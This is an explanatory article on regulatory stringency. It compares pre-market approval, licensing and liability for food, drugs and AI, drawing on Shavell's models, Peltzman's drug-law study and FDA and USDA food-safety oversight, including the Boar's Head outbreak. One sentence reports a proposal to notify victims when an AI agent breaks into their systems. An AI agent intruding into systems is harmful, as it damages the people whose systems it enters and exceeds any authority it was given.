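# How strictly food, buildings, medical devices, software and AI agents are regulated

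## What it means to regulate a product strictly

Product regulation is the set of legal duties that a firm has when it makes or sells something that could hurt people. These duties vary widely by trade. A maker of replacement heart valves needs approval from a public authority before it sells the first one. A café needs a permit for its kitchen but not for its menu. A company that writes accounting software can sell it without prior approval, and will probably face a court or regulator only if something goes wrong. How strictly to regulate artificial intelligence has become a contested political question, especially for AI agents, which take actions through software tools with limited human direction.

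People often compare AI with food when they argue publicly about how strictly it is regulated. Lionel Levine, who teaches and researches AI safety, wrote in the Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) that a New York street vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and a health inspection, while a company can train a powerful AI model without even writing a safety plan. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said in a late 2025 debate, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. That December, The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) quoted Tegmark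 calling American AI companies "less regulated than restaurants". Two days later Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) quoted a stronger version: "less regulated than sandwiches—basically not regulated at all". By July 2026 an interviewer on Democracy Now! was quoting the line back to Tegmark. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar comparison with washing machines and cartons of milk, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026).

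### What the sandwich claim gets right and what it omits

These sayings do not all compare the same things. A sandwich shop is a business on a site, like an AI developer, while a sandwich is a product, like a model. The shop needs permission to open, but nobody reviews a new filling before it goes on the menu. Tegmark's proposed "FDA for AI" would make companies convince experts that a model is safe before selling it, which is a stricter requirement than the one for sandwiches.

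The comparison is right that in most countries a company needs nobody's permission to release an AI model. China is the main exception, since providers of public chatbots there have to file with the internet regulator. In a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark argued that a company across the street from the sandwich shop could legally release a superintelligence because it has no safety standard to meet. Even government testing depends on companies' consent. Reuters noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that assesses models, sees them before release under voluntary agreements. Levine's remark about safety plans came six months before New York enacted the RAISE Act, a law on the most capable models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* records.

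The claim omits the law that applies to everyone. Ball replied to Tegmark that a company has to answer in civil court if it releases a system recklessly, or with gross negligence, and causes death, injury or loss of property. OpenAI and Google already faced such suits over their chatbots, and Ball expected the companies to lose some of them. State attorneys general use older consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) adds cybersecurity, employment and intellectual property law, and notes that the United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Business customers also have a claim under contract law when a product doesn't do what the seller promised, within the limits the contract sets.

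Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that this older law can stop dangerous products before anyone builds them. In Teachout's account, the securities regulator can block a share offering that hides a material risk, while a company that discloses a catastrophic risk will scare off the investors it needs to build the product. Solove's *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026), published a month later, quotes such a disclosure from the AI developer Anthropic, which warned in its filing for a share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic filed to sell shares despite this risk, which does not fit the sequence Teachout describes.

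Solove, a law professor, thinks AI escapes rules that apply to nearly everything else, and contrasts it with a tiger. If a tiger gets out and mauls someone, its keeper is strictly liable, which means the keeper pays whether or not anyone was careless. Ball described AI developers' liability in terms of recklessness and gross negligence, which are far harder for a victim to prove. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma 2025) observes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. "Basically not regulated at all" is therefore wrong as a description of the law, though it may fairly describe how the law feels from inside a company. Deciding between those two readings requires a measure of stringency, meaning how much a rule demands of a firm, judged by what the firm must show, when, to whom, and what follows if it fails.

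Calling a product strictly regulated, in this sense, is not praise for the rules. Ball told Tegmark that America over-regulates sandwiches, and a person can accept the comparison between products and conclude that the sandwich rules should be repealed.

### Three tools

The first tool is a check before sale, in which the maker has to show that its product meets set requirements. The burden depends heavily on who makes the final decision. Under pre-market approval, a public authority reviews the evidence and must agree before the product can be sold. Under outside certification, an independent body tests the product or audits the maker and issues a certificate; the maker commonly chooses and pays that body. Under self-declaration, the maker runs the tests, keeps the file and signs a statement that the product complies, and an authority may or may not ask to see the file later. All three can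 accurately be described as safety checks before release. European law calls checks against set requirements conformity assessment, whether the maker or an outside body carries them out.

Smith's examples are regulated in different ways. An airliner needs a certificate from an aviation authority. A washing machine can normally be sold in the EU on its maker's own declaration that it meets the rules. Inspectors visit the farms and dairies that produce milk, but no official approves each carton. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reported that Smith called the biggest and most important issue whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Of his examples, only the airliner is a precedent for such sign-off. The washing machine shows that a product can be subject to many safety rules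 without needing government approval.

The second tool is licensing. An authority grants a licence to a person, a firm or a site, and can take it away. The taco vendor's course and the cart's inspection are both examples. Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would develop technical and ethical standards for each field and police their own profession. The aim is to move control over design from companies to engineers. People often call product approval "licensing" as well. Ball summed up Tegmark's proposal as "a kind of licensing regime", although Tegmark had described something closer to a drug trial, with independent experts weighing the evidence on each product.

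The third tool is enforcement after harm, through recalls, orders, fines and lawsuits. A firm can sell without prior approval, and the threat of paying later is supposed to make it careful. This works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the firm, and the firm can pay. Ball conceded that if a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave the victims mostly uncompensated. To help people notice harm, Smith also proposed a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent has broken into their systems, as companies already do after a data breach.

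### Five questions for comparing regimes

Since most trades face a mixture of these tools, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What triggers a duty? It may be a sale, a stated use, the size of the firm, or an injury. Ball pointed out that a sandwich shop runs on computers, some of which helped to order the ham, and that nobody regulates those computers for their part in delivering it. The duty attaches to serving food. Tegmark would attach it to the AI system itself, whenever plausible experts think that the system could cause harm.

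2. What must the firm show? Tegmark's model is a number for the whole product. A reactor builder, in Tegmark's account, must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and may then choose any design that meets the figure. Ball answered that aviation rules do not ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will not crash. They ask for many smaller statements: that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, or that the supplier has someone in charge of risk. Ball doubts that anyone can yet write such statements for a system as general as a large AI model. A rule can also ask only that a safety plan exist, which is much less than either.

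3. Who checks? The answer may be the firm itself, a certifier that the firm pays, a public authority, or nobody until a judge does. It also matters whether the checker has the power to refuse.

4. What happens when the product changes? Rules on change control settle which alterations to an approved product need a fresh review. The sandwich shop can rewrite its menu every morning. For software, which may change every week, a strict answer here could cost a firm more than the original approval did.

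5. What follows a failure? The range runs from a letter asking for corrections to a recall, a fine, the loss of a licence or unlimited damages. The likelihood of the penalty counts as well as its size.

A regime can be strict on one question and lenient on another. The rules for the taco cart, for example, are demanding on the third question and require almost nothing on the fourth. To rank regimes on a single scale, one has to decide how much weight to give each question, and the slogans include no such weighting.

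### Attempts to put a number on it

Researchers have tried to measure strictness from the text of the rules. The best-known attempt is RegData, a dataset that Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin introduced in 2015. It counts words that impose a binding duty, such as "shall" and "must", in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) built on that count to find agencies that an AI regulator could learn from. They warn against reading their scores as a definitive ranking.

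Besides binding words, the paper measures the share of an agency's staff with a doctorate, and how often terms for risk assessment and for uncertainty appear in its rules. For enforcement, it takes each agency's thousand largest fines since 2000, keeps only those on companies now in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, and combines their total value with the number of especially heavy fines. The figures below are percentiles among US agencies, with 100 the highest. A dash means the paper gives no separate figure.

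| Agency | Binding words | Staff with doctorates | Fines on large firms | Risk-assessment terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 98 | – | 90 | 95 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 98 | – | 78 | 94 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 |
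| Coast Guard | 100 | – | 40 | 87 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor may run at all, so most people would consider it among the strictest regulators. But it ranks just below the middle on fines, probably because an agency that can withhold permission seldom needs to fine anyone. Fines also understate how strict the FDA is, because it generally makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them, and the fines database leaves out such orders.

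Word counts also give some odd results. The FDA's food labelling rule scores highest of all the agency's regulations in the think tank's text-based comparison, above any rule on the approval of drugs or devices. Long, detailed rules use "must" many times, whereas a flat ban on selling without approval needs it only once. Searches for risk terms also return irrelevant passages, such as ones on interest rates in a search for "rate risk". Anderson-Samways and colleagues had planned to measure attention to rare catastrophes, the kind of risk that worries Tegmark most, but dropped the measure because they could not get valid results. The doctorate figure doesn't account for agencies' use of outside expert panels.

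Some evidence supports counting rules as a measure of strictness. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jones, which found that heavily regulated American facilities did more to manage and prevent pollution than lightly regulated ones. But the heavily regulated facilities also tended to belong to large companies, which have more staff and money for this work, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Another approach is to measure what firms spend on complying with federal paperwork. This measures the burden on firms but is a poor guide to safety, since a simple ban can require hardly any paperwork.

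None of these figures can answer the sandwich question, because Levine lists New York permits, which a count of federal rules leaves out.

The larger gap is between rules on paper and rules that somebody enforces. A count of binding words gives the same score to a duty that inspectors check every month and to one that everybody has forgotten. Three of the five regulatory experts whom Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed said that how often a term appears in the code is a poor guide to what an agency does from day to day. The fines measure helps a little, but it covers whole agencies and cannot show whether a particular rule is enforced. With AI, the written rules can make regulation look stricter or looser than it is in practice. American injury law binds every developer but has so far produced few victories for plaintiffs against technology companies. The British institute's tests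 of unreleased models rest on no binding duty, so they would add nothing to a count of "shall" and "must".

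## Why regulators check some products before sale and punish others after harm

Economists judge safety law by whether it makes firms take the right amount of care, which is the point beyond which another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used this test in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) to compare lawsuits after harm with safety rules that apply beforehand. He named four factors that determine which works better: whether the firm or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

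### What a firm saves by being careful

The ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit fit into a short formula, which Shavell (1983) set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and D the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

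x + p(x)D

The firm faces a smaller sum. It pays only if a court holds it liable, which has a probability of q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, A. So it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(D, A)

where min(D, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. The firm's sum matches society's only if q is 1 and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise it has a reason to spend too little.

Suppose a precaution costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 5% to 1%. Expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, falls from $5m to $1m, so society avoids $4m of expected harm by spending $1m. Now suppose the firm has only $10m in assets to lose and a 50% chance of being held liable if the accident happens. Its own expected loss falls from $250,000 to $50,000. It would spend $1m to save $200,000, so it skips the precaution.

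The threat of a lawsuit would change that decision only if the chance of liability, q, multiplied by the amount the firm can pay reached $25m. If q is 50%, the firm would need $50m in assets. Courts could double the damages to make up for the cases that victims never win, but this firm can pay no more than $10m. The pandemic that Ball described to Tegmark raises the same problem on a far larger scale.

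Shavell thought both weaknesses were common. A dam collapse or a hotel fire can easily cost more than the owner has, and even a large firm can do more harm than it could pay for. A lung cancer patient may be unable to tell whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Some harms are spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worth the trouble.

### What a regulator does not know

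A mandatory standard avoids both weaknesses, because the firm has to take the required care whether or not anyone could sue it. But deciding how much care to require is difficult. In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best it can do is choose the level that suits the average firm. As a result, firms that could do less harm than average spend too much on care, and those that could do more spend too little.

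In a numerical example, Shavell assumed that the harm an accident would cause varied evenly across firms, from $10,000 to $100,000. If regulators used a single standard and there was no liability, the best standard required each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Whether that standard worked better than liability depended on how likely firms were to pay for the harm they caused.

| Firms' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better single tool | Best standard alongside liability |
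|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Liability outperformed regulation even when a third of victims never sued and the worst accidents caused more damage than firms could pay for. This was largely because the potential harm varied tenfold across firms, so any single standard was a poor fit. When firms are much alike, one standard suits nearly all of them, and regulation more easily outperforms liability.

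The regulator can also be better informed than the firm, since judging an environmental or health risk may take medical or ecological expertise that the firm lacks. Shavell extended the model to include a danger that only the regulator understood, which added $0, $10,000 or $20,000 to the harm. With liability also in force, the best standard was $0, $70 or $81 respectively. It was $0 when the danger added no harm because firms that could not rule out the danger were already taking more than enough care.

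Shavell left the costs of running each system out of the formula but thought they favoured liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator also has to check firms that would never have had an accident.

Shavell thought existing law roughly followed these factors. If someone chops down a tree and it lands on a neighbour's garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and whoever cut it down could judge the risk at least as well as any official. By contrast, an authority can easily find out the right way to pasteurise milk, and the same method applies to every dairy. Shavell offered this view tentatively, since interest groups also influence which rules a country adopts.

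### The two errors of approval

Shavell's standard is a level of care, and a firm that meets it can operate. Pre-market approval is a yes-or-no decision about a product. The authority can err by approving a product that harms people, or by delaying or refusing a good one, so that people who need it go without. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing on drugs in 1973 that "you are choosing one set of deaths and suffering" against another.

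Approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one have very different political consequences, as Seidman argued in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). If an approved drug causes harm, a committee can invite the victims to testify, and there is an official who signed the approval. Patients who die because a drug arrived late usually never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, said that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one in its history that investigated a failure to approve. Officials who want to avoid criticism will therefore ask for more data before approving a drug.

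Seidman also gives evidence of pressure to approve drugs. Congressional interest probably helped one drug, L-dopa, reach the market. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval and harassed them when they raised doubts. A later official inquiry found that senior staff had sidelined reviewers they considered too hostile to drug companies, although it did not find that the industry controlled the agency. Regulators therefore do not always err towards caution, because managers or companies can push against the asymmetry in public blame.

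### Peltzman's estimate of the cost of caution

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the second error. It is about the 1962 American drug law, which Congress passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in babies in Europe. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The 1962 law also required them to prove that it worked, removed the deadline for the agency's decision and gave the agency control over human trials.

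The number of new chemical entities, drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years up to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

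Peltzman then estimated that patients lost $300m to $400m a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50m more because older drugs faced less competition. Patients also wasted less on ineffective drugs, but that saving was far smaller than the loss, even on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribe. Peltzman cut the saving by more than half because demand for ineffective drugs tended to fall anyway. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on all American spending on drugs.

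The law could still have been worthwhile if it had mostly stopped bad drugs, but Peltzman thought it had not. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same figures. One of the tests is less clear. By Peltzman's reading of the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964–70. With so few drugs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is not good evidence that the FDA was choosing at random.

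The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist and had studied totals rather than individual drugs, declined. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, could answer Nelson. He compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that America had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that American patients were missing nothing.

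That established a delay, but not how much of it the law had caused. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had attributed the entire unexplained fall in new drugs to regulation. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who might have become more careful under any law. Better science had also made safety testing more thorough and more expensive. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, where the rules were looser, although part of that fall came from American firms bringing fewer drugs there. When Grabowski and colleagues re-ran an earlier model with more years of data, its measure of used-up discoveries no longer had a significant effect. Regulation probably explains a good part of the decline, but Peltzman's figure is better read as an upper estimate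 of its effect on the number of new drugs.

In his 1973 paper, Peltzman measured the effect of adding proof of effectiveness to a system that already required approval for safety. The paper therefore does not show what a country would gain by abolishing approval, although people often apply it to broader questions of this kind. It also does not cover the law's effect on safety.

People still argue about that effect. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who wrote in the winter of 2024–25 that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy and has caused deaths for six decades. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law. But Seidman records that about 20,000 American patients received it as an experimental drug, and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 law tightened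 the rules on such testing.

The more recent *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a vaccine by a month during a pandemic does far more harm than delaying most drugs by a month, so the finding is useful for judging emergency approvals but not ordinary ones.

### When the danger lies in the user

Once a drug is approved, any doctor can generally prescribe it as they see fit. A congressional aide told Seidman that doctors would misuse a new drug, so approving it meant putting "another weapon in their hands". Seidman pointed out that this is a reason to control how doctors practise, and that banning the drug is a clumsy way to do it. Wardell proposed releasing new drugs earlier, but at first only to doctors and institutions equipped to monitor patients.

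When harm depends on who uses a product, licensing users has an advantage over both product approval and lawsuits. It can keep the product from people who would misuse it without denying it to everyone else. Licensing does little good if the product fails just as often when experts use it.

### Using the tools together

Shavell's example supports combining safety standards with liability. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard fell from $86.12 to $70, and it affected only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. The other firms spent more than the standard required because they feared having to pay damages. Liability was weakest with assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, where it added nothing to the standard.

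*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a separate reason to combine safety regulation with liability, one that applies even if no firm escapes lawsuits or runs out of money. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court decides it was careless, but it has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will expect.

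Suppose a firm has reached the ideal level of care, so that spending another $100,000 would prevent exactly $100,000 of expected harm. Its total expected harm is $1m, and it sees a 50% chance that a court would find it careless. The extra spending would save it $50,000 in expected damages, half of the harm prevented. If nobody knows what courts will demand, the spending might also cut the chance of being found careless by only three percentage points, worth $30,000. The firm would then save $80,000 by spending $100,000, so it takes less care than it should. If the courts' standard is well known, the same spending might cut that chance by 20 points, worth $200,000, so the firm takes more care than the ideal.

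The 1987 working paper version gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. In the model, a legal minimum always makes firms more careful. That helps with a new technology whose legal duties are unclear, but makes things worse if firms are already overspending to protect themselves in court. The best minimum is lower than the ideal level of care, because fear of the courts pushes firms some way above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed a gap in the original argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding what they called a mild premise.

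Strict liability avoids this particular uncertainty, because the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, but it does not solve the problem of firms that cannot pay. A low minimum standard works only if victims can still sue a firm that met it. If compliance were a complete defence, firms would have no reason to do more than the minimum, and the regulator would have to raise the minimum to the level that would be right if victims could not sue at all.

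Another reason to use both safety regulation and liability is that money cannot fully compensate victims for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases, using a model where potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk.

### Conditions that favour each tool

The following checks can be made on any product with information about the product, its maker and its past accidents.

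| What to check | Favours enforcement after harm | Favours a check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible harm against the firm's assets and insurance | The firm could pay in full | The harm exceeds what it could pay |
| How often victims of similar harms have obtained payment | Most can identify the firm and win | The harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace |
| Who can judge the risk | The firm knows more, and products differ widely | The authority knows as much, and one requirement fits most products |
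| Number of reviews needed against number of accidents | Many products or versions, few accidents | Few products, frequent or very costly accidents |
| What users lose for each month of delay | A great deal | Little |

Licensing suits products whose accidents depend more on the user's training or premises than on the product itself, if an authority can tell which users are competent.

The checks will often give conflicting results. For example, a new drug can do more harm than its maker could pay for, yet be worth a great deal to patients waiting for it. In such cases, the natural starting point is a modest legal minimum combined with liability for harm, unless firms are so unlikely to pay damages that liability doesn't affect their behavior, or so afraid of the courts that they already take too many precautions.

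A firm ought to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm from an accident, D, multiplied by the reduction in the accident's probability. If such a precaution costs more than the same reduction multiplied by the firm's expected liability, q · min(D, A), the threat of a lawsuit will not be enough to make the firm take it, and somebody has to require it in advance.

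## Food: permits, inspection and recall

Someone who gets food poisoning can seldom prove which meal caused it. Listeriosis, an infection with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, can take weeks to appear, by which time the packaging has been thrown away. A food firm is therefore unlikely to pay for the harm it does, which is one of the two conditions under which Shavell expected lawsuits to fail. Governments act before harm occurs, but they mostly inspect the kitchen or factory and how people work in it. Few foods need approval before they go on sale.

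### Opening a restaurant

State, county or city health departments regulate American restaurants. Most departments follow some edition of the Food Code, a model published by the FDA that has no legal force until a state or locality adopts it. Details vary, but under the model an owner first sends the department plans showing the kitchen's layout and equipment, along with the intended menu. Before the restaurant opens, an inspector visits to check that the kitchen matches the plans and that, for instance, the refrigerators stay cold enough. The department then issues a permit, which the owner cannot transfer to a buyer of the business.

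Someone has to be in charge whenever the restaurant is operating. The code generally expects that person to be a certified food protection manager, who has passed an accredited exam on subjects such as cooking temperatures and keeping raw meat away from salad. Inspectors return unannounced, typically one to three times a year. If they find an immediate danger, such as a sewage leak, the department can suspend the permit at once.

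The owner can change most of the menu freely, but introducing a risky process requires specific permission from the health department, even if the resulting food is ordinary. A sandwich shop that starts curing its own ham, for example, needs this permission and a written plan for controlling the hazards, because badly cured meat can harbour deadly bacteria.

### Running a factory

A company that makes peanut butter deals mainly with the FDA, which oversees nearly 80% of the American food supply. It has to register its factory, but this only requires a form, and the FDA does not inspect the site first. Most of the work of complying comes from the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which Congress passed to make the agency prevent outbreaks instead of reacting to them. A 2015 rule under the act requires most food factories to have a written food safety plan.

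The peanut butter maker first lists the hazards, including salmonella on raw peanuts. It then chooses controls, such as roasting the nuts long enough to kill the bacteria and keeping raw nuts away from roasted ones. It also sets out in the plan who records the roaster's temperature, what happens to a batch that didn't get hot enough, and how the company will check that the controls work. A trained person must review the whole plan at least every three years.

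Each firm writes the controls in this plan for its own product, which avoids the poor fit that Shavell attributes to a single standard. But the FDA does not approve the plan before production starts, so a bad plan can stay in use until an inspector reads it. If a factory's food is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death, the FDA can suspend the factory's registration, which stops it from selling food.

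It is unclear how much illness the plans prevent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence and reported in *Food Safety* (2026) that the FDA had mostly tracked whether firms complied with three of the nine main rules under the act, and had no process for assessing the results of all nine. Fifteen years after Congress passed the act, the FDA had not finished its guidance on analysing hazards.

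### Ingredients that firms can clear themselves

A company can launch a new soup made from familiar ingredients without asking anyone for permission. But since 1958, a company that wants to use a new additive has had to petition the FDA with safety studies, and the agency must find a reasonable certainty of no harm before it authorises the use.

The same law exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or GRAS. Salt and vinegar are the usual examples, but a firm can also decide that a new ingredient is GRAS, often with the help of experts it pays, and start selling it without telling the FDA. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the agency to explore ending this practice, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The rule that the FDA proposed in August 2026 would still let firms judge safety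 themselves, but they would have to send the agency their reasoning.

Under the FDA's proposed rule, a firm could start selling before it sent the agency a notice. If it never sent one, the FDA would consider that when choosing which substances to review and whether to act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Ingredients already on sale would need only a short filing, and Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) lists exceptions for substances the agency has already authorised or accepted. The proposal would also loosen the rules for substances added directly to food. Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that these could escape authorisation if people would swallow very little of them, as substances in food packaging already can.

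The FDA is accepting comments until 9 December 2026. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), firms would have to comply about 20 months after the FDA publishes a final rule. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) expects a significant legal challenge. Even if ingredients did not need FDA approval, notices would help with enforcement after harm, because the FDA cannot look for the effects of an ingredient it does not know about.

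The EU is stricter about new foods. A food that Europeans did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 counts as novel and needs authorisation. Insects and chia seeds have gone through this process. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence, and the European Commission decides with the member states. Traditional foods from outside the EU have a simpler route if people there have eaten them safely for at least 25 years.

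| Product | Who judges safety | Can the firm sell before an authority responds? |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe with established ingredients, US | The firm | Yes |
| GRAS ingredient, current US rules | The firm | Yes, without telling the FDA |
| GRAS ingredient, 2026 proposal | The firm, which must notify the FDA | Yes |
| New food additive, US | The FDA | No |
| Novel food, EU | The EU authorities | No |

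### Inspectors who visit and inspectors who stay

FDA inspectors arrive at American factories unannounced and usually stay for one to four days. The 2011 act sets deadlines for these visits, and GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, found that the FDA missed its targets every year from 2018 to 2023.

| | High-risk factories and warehouses | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | More than 17,000 | Nearly 58,000 |
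| Required inspection | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
| Average cost of a visit | $28,600 | $14,900 |
| Share overdue in 2020 | 40% | 38% |
| Share overdue in 2021 | 49% | 74% |

The FDA came close to its targets in 2018 and 2019, but its counts overstate how well it did even in those years. Nearly a third of the inspections it counted were only attempts, such as visits to factories that turned out to be idle or out of business. Officials blamed the later backlog on a government shutdown and the pandemic. At the costs in the table, meeting both deadlines would take about $335m a year. The agency had 432 investigators in July 2024, and nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire.

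The shortfall in foreign inspections is far larger. The FDA reads the act as requiring 19,200 a year, but it averaged 917. In a 2023 analysis, the agency put the best number at 4,695, but officials told GAO that they lacked the staff for that many too and did not use the figure in planning.

Meat plants have much closer supervision. They need a grant of inspection from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), before they can operate. Government inspectors examine every carcass in a slaughterhouse and visit plants that only process meat at least once per shift. Plants cannot sell meat without the inspection mark, so FSIS can close a plant by suspending inspection. Outside assessors placed inside AI companies have a similar continuing presence but lack the inspectors' legal power.

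The USDA makes daily inspections of factories that pack open-faced ham sandwiches. If the sandwiches have a second slice of bread on top, the factory comes under the FDA instead, which may not visit for years. The claim that AI is less regulated than sandwiches could therefore refer to two very different levels of supervision.

### Tracing an outbreak and recalling the food

To trace an outbreak, laboratories sequence the genome of the bacteria that made each patient ill. A close match between patients in different states suggests a common source. Investigators ask what the patients ate, follow sales and delivery records back to a supplier, and test food and equipment for the same strain.

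Most recalls are voluntary, although a firm that refuses risks bad publicity and larger lawsuits. Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a recall if a food is likely to cause serious harm or death, but it must first give the firm a chance to act, and it has rarely needed the power. USDA cannot order a meat recall, though it can warn the public, detain products and suspend inspection.

The 2024 *Listeria* outbreak from Boar's Head, a large American deli meat company, shows how quickly FSIS can suspend inspection and a company can recall its products. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), the agency opened its investigation on 12 July. On 25 July, Maryland officials confirmed *Listeria* in an unopened package of liverwurst from the company's plant in Jarratt, Virginia, and FSIS suspended inspection of that production line the same day. Boar's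 Head recalled about 208,000 pounds of meat on 26 July. On 29 July, genome tests matched the liverwurst to the outbreak, and FSIS suspended inspection of the whole plant. The company then extended the recall to everything the plant had made since 10 May, more than seven million pounds.

By then people had been eating the meat for weeks. The outbreak infected 61 people in 19 states, and their median age was 78. Sixty of them went to hospital and ten died.

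### What inspectors had already recorded at Boar's Head

In the autumn of 2022, inspectors recorded live beetles in a hallway and food residue on the floor of the liverwurst room at the Boar's Head plant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a letter requesting an investigation into USDA's handling of the plant, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited 69 violations recorded in the year before the outbreak became public. Yet the latest federal reports then available, for January to March 2024, listed no enforcement action against the company, according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*.

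The procedure partly explains this. Each time inspectors recorded a violation, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, but it could then return to production and break the same rule again. FSIS now says that inspectors should consider whether repeated violations point to a wider failure, and it has rewritten their instructions and training accordingly. The inspectors at Jarratt worked for Virginia under an agreement with USDA. They had the same training and duties as federal staff, but federal funding for such programmes had not risen since 2020.

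Laboratory tests did not make up for the weak response. FSIS tested a product sample from Jarratt every month, its highest routine frequency, and never found the contamination. If 1% of a plant's packages contain *Listeria*, testing 12 random packages a year gives only an 11% chance of picking a contaminated one. Raising that chance to 95% would require testing about 300. Even when investigators took 81 samples from the plant in July 2024, the only positive came from a pallet jack, a trolley that moved between the areas for raw and finished meat.

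Under the *Listeria* rule, a company can treat meat after cooking to kill the bacteria, add something that slows their growth, do both, or rely on sanitation alone. The Jarratt plant relied on sanitation alone, and inspectors kept finding that its sanitation was poor.

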